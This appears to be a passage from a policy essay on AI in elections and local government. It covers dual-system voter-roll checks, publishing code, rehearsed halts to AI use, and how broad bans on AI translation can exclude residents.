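Requiring two systems to agree can greatly reduce wrong flags. Suppose a roll has 990,000 eligible voters and 10,000 ineligible ones. Suppose also that each system catches 90% of the ineligible voters and wrongly flags 10% of the eligible ones, and that their errors are independent. If the authority acts only when both systems flag the same person, wrong flags fall from 99,000 to 9,900, and the number of ineligible voters caught falls from 9,000 to 8,100.

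Few authorities would achieve such a good result, because the two systems' errors are rarely independent. If both systems use the same badly digitised roll, both will have the same wrong age. Checking a flag against a second source, such as the paper roll or a birth certificate, is therefore more valuable than buying a second model.

Open code makes it possible to check some systems. Enríquez and colleagues point out that Polis publishes its clustering method, so outsiders can verify how it identifies agreement and shows minority views. Publishing the rules used to check a voter roll, and the number of people each one flags, would have quickly exposed West Bengal's limit of six relatives. Publication is less useful for a language model, because even experts who have the code usually cannot explain why the model left an argument out. Publishing code also does not reveal errors in the data.

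### A tested way to stop

A public body can stop relying on a system only if it has another way to do the work. It should decide in advance what error rate would trigger a halt and who can order it, then rehearse the halt. Deciding early could help avoid delays like the one in Indonesia, where the election commission took 17 days to follow advice to stop displaying vote totals. With an agreed rule, the commission could have hidden the totals automatically once a sample showed too many errors, and left the photographs of the forms online.

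Rehearsing work without AI costs money because staff sometimes take longer than software would. A council could limit the expense by analysing one small consultation a year without AI. Its contract should also let it take its data to another supplier, or it may be unable to stop using the system without losing its records.

### Who loses when useful tools are banned

Broad bans also have drawbacks. Enríquez and colleagues note that translation, text-to-speech and simpler language can bring in people whom public meetings usually exclude. Suppose 1,000 residents each write 100 words in a language the council's staff cannot read. A translator who manages 2,500 words a day would need 40 working days. If the council bans AI translation and cannot pay for the translator, the ban will reduce the influence of the residents it was supposed to protect.

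A ban may also lead staff to hide their use of AI instead of stopping. Many election staff in the Philippines were using AI before their commission had rules on oversight. Staff who expect punishment for using a chatbot may not tell the colleague who checks their draft.

Narrower limits would avoid much of this harm. A council could let AI translate responses but not rank or discard them, and ask bilingual residents to check a sample. This would save less time than automatic sorting, but residents would not have to write in the council's language to be heard.
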